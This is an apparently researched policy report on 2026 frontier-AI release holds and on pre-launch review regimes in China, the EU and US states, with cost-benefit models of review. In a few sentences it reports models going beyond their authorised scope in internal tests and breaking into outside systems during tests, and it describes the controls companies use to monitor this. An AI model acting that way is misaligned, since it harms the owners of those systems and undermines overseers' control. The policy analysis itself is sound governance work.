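GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic argues that risk depends on every developer. In its view, if one company pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", but it wanted to prepare for it.

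Anthropic still has some duties to delay, all concerning models past the automated-research threshold. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Neither duty applies when competitors are close and at least one of them lacks strong safety measures.

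In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause in any other circumstances, and the policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This is a fair answer to the worry that a lone pause achieves nothing, but it also leaves the decision to the company when commercial pressure is highest, which is mainly when outsiders who want a gate want it to apply.

### The holds of 2026

The table lists the holds that developers imposed on themselves. It leaves out GPT-5.6, which OpenAI delayed because the government asked.

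| Model | What the developer held back | From | Until | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Public release | February | June | About four months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Release, and some internal work | 7 August | 3 September | 27 days from warning to first rollout |
| Meta's Muse | Launch | Not known; Meta's chief executive spoke of it on 15 September | Not known | Not known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release | 28 September | No date known | Open |
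| New Anthropic frontier models | General release | Not known; announced 30 November | When misuse classifiers are good enough | Open |
| Anthropic's next model | Start of training | November | January 2027 at the earliest | At least six weeks |

According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He added that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. Selected partners had access to the model in the meantime.

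OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the Astra finding to the night of 6 August. After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI also paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios. The rollout began two days later. The framework's highest rating changed who could use which capabilities but did not prevent the model's release. The 27 days before the rollout may overstate the delay, because OpenAI had not announced an earlier launch date.

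GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a company stopping a planned product. OpenAI halted the rollout over safety concerns its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Less is known about Meta's delay than about the others. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 15 September that the delay was for safety and security reasons, while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

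### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic announced two different holds on 30 November, and some coverage merged them. One is a six-week delay to pretraining, the initial stage of training, which Anthropic moved from November to January, as the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a public release. The other hold, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports separately, is a pause on the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic paused these releases because its misuse classifiers were not yet at the standard it thinks more capable models require. It also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it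 tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

Amodei said no particular incident caused the training delay. Anthropic is using the time to better protect its model weights and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Small-scale research continues during the delay.

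Anthropic will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its safety and security progress by January. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic alone decides what counts as ready, and that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The delay can be partly checked against Anthropic's filing of 26 October for its stock market listing, in which it had already told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches, though critical, believes that the company did delay something.

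Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Both can be right, since a delay can set a company back against its competitors and still be far too short to reduce the risk that much.

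### What the White House Accord adds

The accord that Anthropic and five other companies signed on 29 September calls for checks on how each company runs its own controls. Crowell & Moring describes it as a one-page document with four layers. First, the company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team makes sure that these controls work and fixes any problems. Third, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the external reviewer, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

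Under the milestones of 3 December, which also cover the auditor, each company agreed to form the internal team by 31 December 2026 and to announce by then how it will set up controls to monitor alignment and prevent unexpected access to outside systems (CNA, 2026). The minimum standards and the board committee's review follow in January, though the companies promised only to aim for the committee's date.

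This gives Anthropic a standing outside check, whereas its own policy requires one only in certain cases. The board committees also let people who do not run the company learn about failures. But the auditor checks whether the controls work as intended, not whether a particular model should go on sale, so a company with low standards and excellent monitoring could pass. None of the four layers requires anyone to approve a launch.

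The accord is not legally binding, so a company can miss a date it promised to meet without breaking the law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, which leaves each company to choose its own. The signatories acknowledged that the measures could eventually become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

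### Whether self-review is enough

The holds are good evidence that developers will delay models without a legal order. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for about four months, while the government's later suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days. Developers also acted at stages that a review at public launch would miss, such as the start of training and internal use. They also have information early, and OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day of forming it. An outside agency would have needed access, staff and time to reach the same view.

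Amodei also thinks competition spreads good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. The evidence for this is his own account, but OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access close to an employee's.

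A sceptic would object that nobody can calculate how often self-review fails from a list of holds, because the list leaves out any model that a developer cleared but a competent outsider would have held. A developer that holds some models for a long time may have reviewed the rest carefully or laxly. In the same months, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. These may all have been safe to release, but the holds on other models are not evidence either way.

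It is also unclear how much the holds cost the companies. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the November delay. Tech Trenches warns against crediting the essay with the rise, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. If investors do reward visible caution, that encourages self-review, but it also encourages companies to publicise holds they would have made anyway.

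The two June interventions are the closest examples of the missing cases. In both, officials wanted to hold back a model that its developer was ready to offer widely. It is unclear who was right in either case, because the evidence on Fable 5 is disputed and nobody has published the evidence on GPT-5.6. Several companies' models also broke into outside systems during tests, which is another reason to doubt internal controls, though it concerns testing more than release decisions.

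Amodei wants the authorities to be able to block models, and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Zvi quotes that line with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A fair test of self-review would have independent evaluators see the same evidence as the developer and record their own verdict before each launch, so that others could later compare the two verdicts. Embedded evaluators could do this, and METR, SecureBio and Accenture already work inside Anthropic. But Zvi writes that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

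## What China, the European Union and US states require before a launch

Chinese law requires a company to get a filing number before it opens a generative AI service (one that produces text, images, audio or video) to the public. The European Union and three US states require developers of the most powerful models to report on them, but developers can launch without waiting for an answer.

### How a Chinese filing became a licence

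Article 17 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, requires some providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", as translated in Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that, in practice, regulators apply the article to every public-facing AI service, including chatbots and image generators. The measures do not cover research or purely internal use.

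On paper, Article 17 hardly looks like a pre-launch requirement. It borrows its filing procedure from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms (the software that chooses what a user sees in a feed), which give a company ten working days after its service starts to file. For generative AI, regulators built a second, stricter procedure, known as large-model filing, in which officials test the model before launch. Pi and colleagues note that this procedure has no explicit legal basis. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice had started first and that formal lawmaking might follow.

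Two scholars of Chinese AI policy quoted by Bit Wise disagree about whether China in effect requires a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many firms only register their security assessments and need no licence. Matt Sheehan argued that officials had turned registration into licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Zhang's description fits the older algorithm filing, which lawyers call largely a formality, but later evidence on public chatbots supports Sheehan. The Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) describes a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant as "approved for operation" after it completed the process. According to Pi and colleagues, a company that skips the filing risks a blocked launch, a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible. Some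 app stores refuse new apps that lack a registration number.

### The steps of a Chinese filing

The company that offers the service to the public files it. If the company only calls a model that someone else has already filed, for instance through a programming interface, it completes a simpler registration with the local regulator. The Guangzhou government's guide for applicants, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, exempts these companies from the security assessment report.

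Under the guide, a company making a full filing first contacts the provincial cyberspace office and gets a form. It assesses its own model, then submits the results with its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model. If it fails, the company changes the paperwork or the model and submits again. If it passes, the province sends the file to the national regulator, which checks the documents and tests the model again. A model that passes there receives a filing number. If it fails, the company has to start the launch filing again.

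The company also supplies two kinds of test account, one with its extra content moderation on and one with it off, so officials can see both what the public would get and how the model behaves without that moderation. American developers give CAISI similar versions voluntarily, but in China the accounts are part of a mandatory application.

Applicants are never permanently rejected, as one of Bit Wise's lawyers pointed out, because they can always adjust the model and try again. Some may keep doing this for a long time. The regulator publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate or find out which models it held back and why.

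### What the tests measure

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 has set the pass marks since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks and requires companies to build three banks of questions and update them at least monthly. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

| Test | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
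|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model give safe answers? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Does it refuse what it should refuse? | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should answer? | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health. A model therefore has to discuss politically sensitive subjects without giving forbidden answers.

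The standard also covers training data. A company may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". When reviewers later check at least 4,000 training items of each content type by hand, at least 96% must be acceptable.

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and useless answers, matter mainly in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

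This standard is formally only a recommendation, as the "T" in its number indicates, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for large-model filing. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among its drafters. They know what is technically feasible, but they also helped set the test that their smaller rivals must pass. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

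### How long approval takes

The 2022 filing rules give regulators 30 working days to accept a complete filing and issue a number. They include no provision allowing a company to launch if regulators miss the deadline, so the launch stays on hold by default.

Large-model filing takes longer in practice. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, puts the usual time at two to five months for newly developed models and two to three for services built on existing ones. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance for applicants had cut the city's average from four months to two (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Better preparation can evidently shorten a review, though the average alone does not show whether officials also tested less.

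A company can launch abroad while it waits, because the measures cover only services offered to the public in China. Bit Wise expected some companies to do this or to focus on business customers, where regulation is lighter.

### A mandatory gate at scale

China's government has reviewed far more AI services than any voluntary American scheme has. The regulator had approved 190 by August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 by the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest periodic notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026, with another 955 applications registered under a lighter procedure.

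The pace of filings has also risen. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) recorded that 48 services completed their filings in January and February 2026. In September and October, 133 services completed theirs. These volumes are manageable because provinces screen applications first, companies follow a common standard when preparing them, and services that reuse a filed model skip the heaviest paperwork.

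The regulator may not be reviewing this volume of filings carefully, however. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that it was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting full review to high-risk models. Pi and colleagues are also unsure whether officials can verify the detailed technical material they demand. By July 2026 a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits and Tree, so many products have evidently reached users in breach of some rule. That is over six times the number of services and applications filed or registered by October, though some of the 14,000 may have filed properly and broken other rules.

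Chinese companies have kept launching new AI services under mandatory pre-release review, which weakens the claim that such a requirement must halt an AI industry. But the Chinese record can't show how many launches the requirement delayed or discouraged. Local governments also ease the burden with subsidies. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, so registration serves industrial policy as well as control.

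The biggest gap for frontier models is in the review of updates. Qian found that the registry tracks model families and rarely individual versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. DeepSeek first appeared in the algorithm registry in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it famous. The national standard requires a company to repeat its safety assessment after an important update, but the company does this itself. A company could therefore pass the national review with a modest model and later add much stronger capabilities without a second visible filing. Regulators stay in contact with providers after launch, according to Bit Wise, and may well test some updates informally.

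### Why the Chinese record says little about catastrophe

Chinese reviewers mainly check whether a model will produce forbidden content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) concludes that Chinese measures primarily target content and security harms and do less to prevent catastrophes. The standard includes terrorism and national security among its 31 risks but has no test of uplift.

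The pass mark also works better for ordinary harmful content than for catastrophic risks. A model passes even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers are bad. That may be tolerable when the bad answers are rude or defamatory. But a working recipe for a pathogen counts the same as an insult, even though one such answer could do serious harm however good the other 999 are.

Question banks also work poorly for testing agents, because the danger lies in what an agent does over many steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that China's rules do not cover agents at all, although a government framework revised in September 2025 lists them among the risks to be governed. The filing duty applies to public services in China, so it does not clearly cover a developer that only posts a model's weights for download.

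The parts of China's process that carry over to a review of frontier models are mostly administrative: compulsory test accounts, published pass marks, regional screening and a lighter track for reused models. A country could keep all of these and replace the test questions.

### The European Union's reports

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) targets severe harm more directly, but it has no approval step. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

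Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers plan the size of a training run in advance, so the notice may arrive months before launch. The developer can argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

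Before and after release, the developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives specific steps for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

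Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They write a framework that defines how much risk they will accept, and confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. They also promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. OpenAI and Anthropic already review their own models in a similar way, but under the Code a public authority sees the reasoning.

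Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they release the model. The report describes the model, the evaluations, the safeguards and the case for release. If the AI Office believes that a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. Users could then have the model for three weeks before officials can read the complete safety case. Even a full report delivered at the deadline leaves officials no time to study it before launch, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply.

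### What the Commission can do after release

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents. If they are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers must give it access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93 the Commission can then ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

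The EU can remove a model from its market, but only by making a case against it. The procedure is much more formal than the one Anthropic faced in June. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, although in urgent cases it can act without hearing from the company. A European company can challenge the decision before the EU courts, which can cancel or change a fine.

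These protections reduce the chance of a mistaken recall, but they also make it harder to recall a model quickly. The delay matters most for open-weight models, because a recall cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

### Three US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Before or when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

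The large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives some legal force to what used to be company policy. If a developer releases a model above a risk level its framework forbids, the attorney general can sue. A vague framework is much harder to violate, so developers can reduce their legal risk through careful drafting as well as careful conduct. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any large developer.

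California's law also covers internal deployment. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The law doesn't give the office power to halt that use.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, requiring a published framework and a report at or before deployment. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text dropped this ban. Even under the ban, no reviewer would have applied that standard before release.

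Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds mandatory audits from 2028. An auditor could catch a developer that doesn't follow its published framework, which a state office would struggle to detect from the developer's own reports. No audit has taken place under the law yet, so its effect on release dates is unknown.

None of the three states makes a developer wait for approval. A company can publish an accurate and alarming report and launch the model at the same time, provided that its own framework allows this. The report may still influence the decision, because customers, journalists and courts can read it, and some executives would rather postpone a launch than publish such a report. The federal window of up to 30 days does not force a developer to wait either, because participation is voluntary.

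### The requirements compared

| | China | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A generative AI service offered to the public in China | Training above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | In California and New York, training above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Evidence | Security assessment, test questions, documents and test accounts | Notification, model evaluations and a model report | Published frameworks and reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 |
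| Prior approval | Yes, in practice | No | No |
| Time limit | 30 working days for a complete filing; usually two to five months in practice | No review period; the report is due at release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | No review period; reports are due at or before deployment |
| Power to block | Yes, by withholding the filing number; also takedown | Not in advance; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None through these reporting duties; the states can seek penalties |
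| Route of appeal | None specific to the filing; the company revises and files again | Hearing before the Commission, then the EU courts | The developer can contest penalties in court |

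## Deciding whether a public review is worth its delay

Of the governments compared above, only China's makes developers wait for an answer before a public launch. Whether others should do the same depends on how much harm the wait would prevent and how much benefit would be lost by waiting.

### The test

A review pays for itself when the harm it averts is greater than the benefit lost by waiting plus the cost of false holds. Averaged over all the models under review, the condition is

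p × c × H > (d × b) + (1 − p) × f × e × b

where

- p is the share of models that still have a serious flaw when their developers are ready to launch;
- c is the share of those flaws that the reviewer catches in time to avert the harm;
- H is the harm one flawed model would do if nobody caught the flaw;
- d is the number of days the review adds to a launch;
- b is the benefit the public loses for each day without the model;
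- f is the share of sound models that the reviewer wrongly holds; and
- e is the number of extra days a false hold lasts.

H includes only marginal harm, which shrinks as other developers catch up. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that restraint by closed developers works only until open models reach the same level. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test that CEPS cites, the success rate of AI agents rose from 5% to 96% in about two years. If an open model with the same hacking skills appears six months after a closed one, blocking the closed model prevents at most six months of attacks. Those months may still be valuable if hospitals and utilities use them to repair their software. H also excludes harm from flaws that the developer would have caught without a public review, and developers do hold back some models on their own.

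The daily benefit, b, differs from the developer's lost revenue. A customer who has to wait usually keeps using an older model or switches to a rival's, so the public loses only the difference in quality. Some losses are permanent, though. If a bank's security team gets a better model a month late, an attacker may find a flaw in the bank's systems before the team does.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose 2% of models are seriously flawed, and the review catches half of the flaws and averts the harm. It then prevents one disaster in every 100 launches. Suppose the review also delays each launch by 30 days, and each day costs the public $10 million. The delay costs $300 million per launch, or $30 billion over 100 launches. The review breaks even if the one disaster it prevents would have done $30 billion of harm.

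False holds raise that figure a little. Suppose the reviewer wrongly holds 5% of the 98 sound models, or about five, for another 60 days each. Each hold costs $600 million, which adds about $3 billion over the 100 launches. The break-even harm is then about $33 billion.

In this example, the routine wait causes ten times as much loss as the reviewer's mistakes, because every developer has to go through it. The table changes one assumption at a time and still counts the false holds.

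| Change to the example | Break-even harm |
|---|---|
| No change | $33 billion |
| 10% of the models under review are flawed | $6.5 billion |
| 0.2% are flawed | $330 billion |
| The reviewer catches 90% of flaws | $18 billion |
| The review adds only 5 days, because it overlaps with the developer's own preparations | $8 billion |
| Each day of delay costs $1 million | $3.3 billion |
| The reviewer wrongly holds 30% of sound models | $48 billion |

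A designer can therefore make a pre-release review much more worthwhile by covering fewer, riskier models, or by running the review alongside work the developer has to do anyway. Assessing developers at regular intervals instead of before each launch would remove most of the wait.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a catastrophe at more than $1 billion of damage from a single incident. At the costs in the example, a review would have to prevent a $1 billion catastrophe in about one launch in three to pay for itself. Holding every frontier model for a 30-day review therefore makes sense mainly as protection against much larger disasters.

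The test treats a 1% chance of losing $33 billion as equal to a sure loss of $330 million. Many people would pay more than that to avoid the risk, for the same reason they insure their houses. A government that shares this attitude could reasonably accept a review that falls somewhat short of breaking even.

### The inputs nobody can estimate yet

Two of the inputs are manageable. The law can set the number of days, and economists could estimate the daily benefit of a new model from what customers pay for it and how much more they get done with it than with the old one.

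The share of flawed models is much harder to estimate. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 3/n. So even 300 launches without a disaster would be consistent with a disaster rate of nearly 1% per launch. Past launches are also a poor guide because older models could do much less. A long safe record with models that couldn't find software flaws is little evidence that models able to find them are safe.

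Nobody knows the size of the harm either, since it depends on who attacks, what they attack and how quickly the defenders react. The success of a review is also hard to observe, because if the reviewer catches a flaw and the developer repairs it, nobody finds out what the flaw would have done.

False holds are just as hard to count. Anthropic and the officials involved disagree about whether the suspension of Fable 5 was one. Researchers who study drug approval can check the later safety records of many approved products, but no comparable record exists for frontier models.

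With so many unknowns, the test can't settle the question on its own, but it can show what each side has to believe. At the example's costs, supporters of a 30-day gate have to believe that it would avert more than about $330 million of expected harm per launch, and opponents have to believe that it would avert less. Neither belief is unreasonable, and evidence about a particular model's capabilities could change either one substantially.

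### Why waiting can be optimal

Economists have modeled the problem either without the missing numbers or by assuming values for them. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, but every year without a disaster makes one less likely. If a disaster does happen, some sectors can't switch back. One of their examples is schools that keep using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

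A sector should switch to the technology once this year's gain from switching exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that the disaster happens this year, times the chance that the sector is then stuck with the technology, times the discounted loss from being stuck. The loss from being stuck differs between sectors, so the least dangerous sectors should switch first, with the rest following as confidence grows.

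Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming, an average of 20 years before it arrives, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back from the new technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it adds 1.8 points, adoption should take almost 60.

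Faster growth in a technology's power can justify slower adoption for two reasons. First, damage is assumed to grow with the technology's power, so faster growth means a bigger disaster. Second, faster growth makes future gains so large that a short delay matters little by comparison. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, however, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

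In this model, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The government could correct this with a different tax for each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if it can't, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can do better than no regulation.

The 40- and 60-year figures do not apply to a pre-release review. They depend partly on the assumption that the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so nobody has a reason to switch. More importantly, people in the model learn about the risk only by waiting to see whether a disaster happens. With the example's numbers, 30 days without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one from 20% to about 19.9%. A month's wait is therefore of almost no use unless someone runs tests during it. The model is a better argument for keeping AI out of certain dangerous uses for years than for delaying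 every launch by a month.

Acemoglu and Lensman also say when their conclusion fails. If early use teaches people how to use the technology safely, some experimentation may be worthwhile. If regulation or something else can prevent misuse, faster adoption can be the best policy. The second condition matters for frontier models because their safeguards are meant to prevent misuse.

### Why approval can beat taxes and liability

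A government that wants developers to take account of harm has less burdensome options than pre-release review. It can tax risky models or make developers pay for any damage afterwards. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) try to show when these options are not enough. Their paper has not been peer reviewed.

The analysis assumes one developer, two periods and a harm of unknown size that falls on everyone, including people who don't use the model. The developer is more optimistic about the harm than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic. Releasing the model to a limited group in the first period may reveal how harmful it is, and the developer can still withdraw it in the second.

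In the simplest case, society should release the model to everyone at once if

u − i ≥ (N + χ) × h

where u is the product's value to a user, i is the expected harm to that user, N is the number of households, and h is the harm that one more user is expected to cause each household. The symbol χ (chi) is the developer's own exposure to the harm, between none and as much as one household's. The developer counts only χ × h on the right-hand side. It therefore launches in many cases where the harm to the other N households outweighs the gain, and its optimism makes h look smaller as well.

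Liability would solve the problem if everyone agreed about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little in damages, so the threat doesn't change its decision much. An upfront tax could make up for the optimism, but the regulator would have to base it on the developer's private beliefs. A developer that had to report those beliefs would overstate its worry to lower its tax.

A limit on the number of users avoids both problems because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer thinks. In the first stage, the regulator either allows a full release or restricts the model to a test group. In the second, it uses the results to approve or withdraw the model. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this policy produces the best possible outcome in their model. Unlike liability, it still works when the developer is too small to pay for all the damage it might cause.

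This supports a gate that opens in stages under the regulator's control. Guerreiro and colleagues use "beta test" to mean a small release to real users, and they cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example. A month of closed government testing is different, but it could serve the same purpose if the testers learn as much. The researchers also leave out the fixed costs of testing, and they note that including these would mean some models are neither tested nor released.

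If a release is irreversible, their model has no test stage, and the regulator must allow or forbid the release based on what it already knows. Open-weight releases are close to irreversible. A reviewer could still test the weights before the developer uploads them, but their model doesn't include this option.

The most debatable assumption is that the outcome should be judged by society's view of the risk. If the developer is optimistic because it knows more, the "optimal" policy will produce false holds. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers are much better informed, the disagreement is small and courts can enforce damages. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out a significant risk, regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

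An earlier version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found instead that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough alone, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap. The change shows how much these results depend on the set-up. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans models two competing paths of technology and finds that liability does better than restrictions in advance in many scenarios. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Gans has also shown that learning through use can justify faster adoption if people can reverse it.

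So the theoretical case for a gate is strongest for a model whose harm would be very large, whose developer couldn't pay for it, and whose release nobody could undo. It is weak for an ordinary update whose problems would show up quickly and in small amounts.

Another argument starts from drug regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as the title of Carpenter and Ezell's paper *An FDA for AI?* suggests. *Certified Safe* (2024), a policy report that cites their paper, calls for "earnest consideration" of approval for frontier models, but recommends that governments take several preparatory steps before applying it. The report also notes that the FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those devices have stated medical uses, so a reviewer knows what a trial should measure. A frontier model has no single use, and the analogy fails if nobody can say which tests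 would show that the model is safe.

### What delays have cost so far

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the largest study of delayed AI releases. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each release with the US launch and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

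The researchers attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine mainly to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. According to Euronews (2026), companies most often blame the EU's Digital Markets Act, the AI Act and data protection rules. GovAI found that data protection rules, especially those on training with personal data, were the main regulatory barrier. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

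European users rarely missed the best model. The study found one case, Claude 3 Opus, which reached the EU's web users 71 days late while it ranked first on a widely used index. Developers in the EU could build on it from the first day. Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies delayed or withheld no publicly released model in either market. GovAI suggests that the companies' compliance teams had matured and that regulators had explained how their rules applied. It also suggests that US national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

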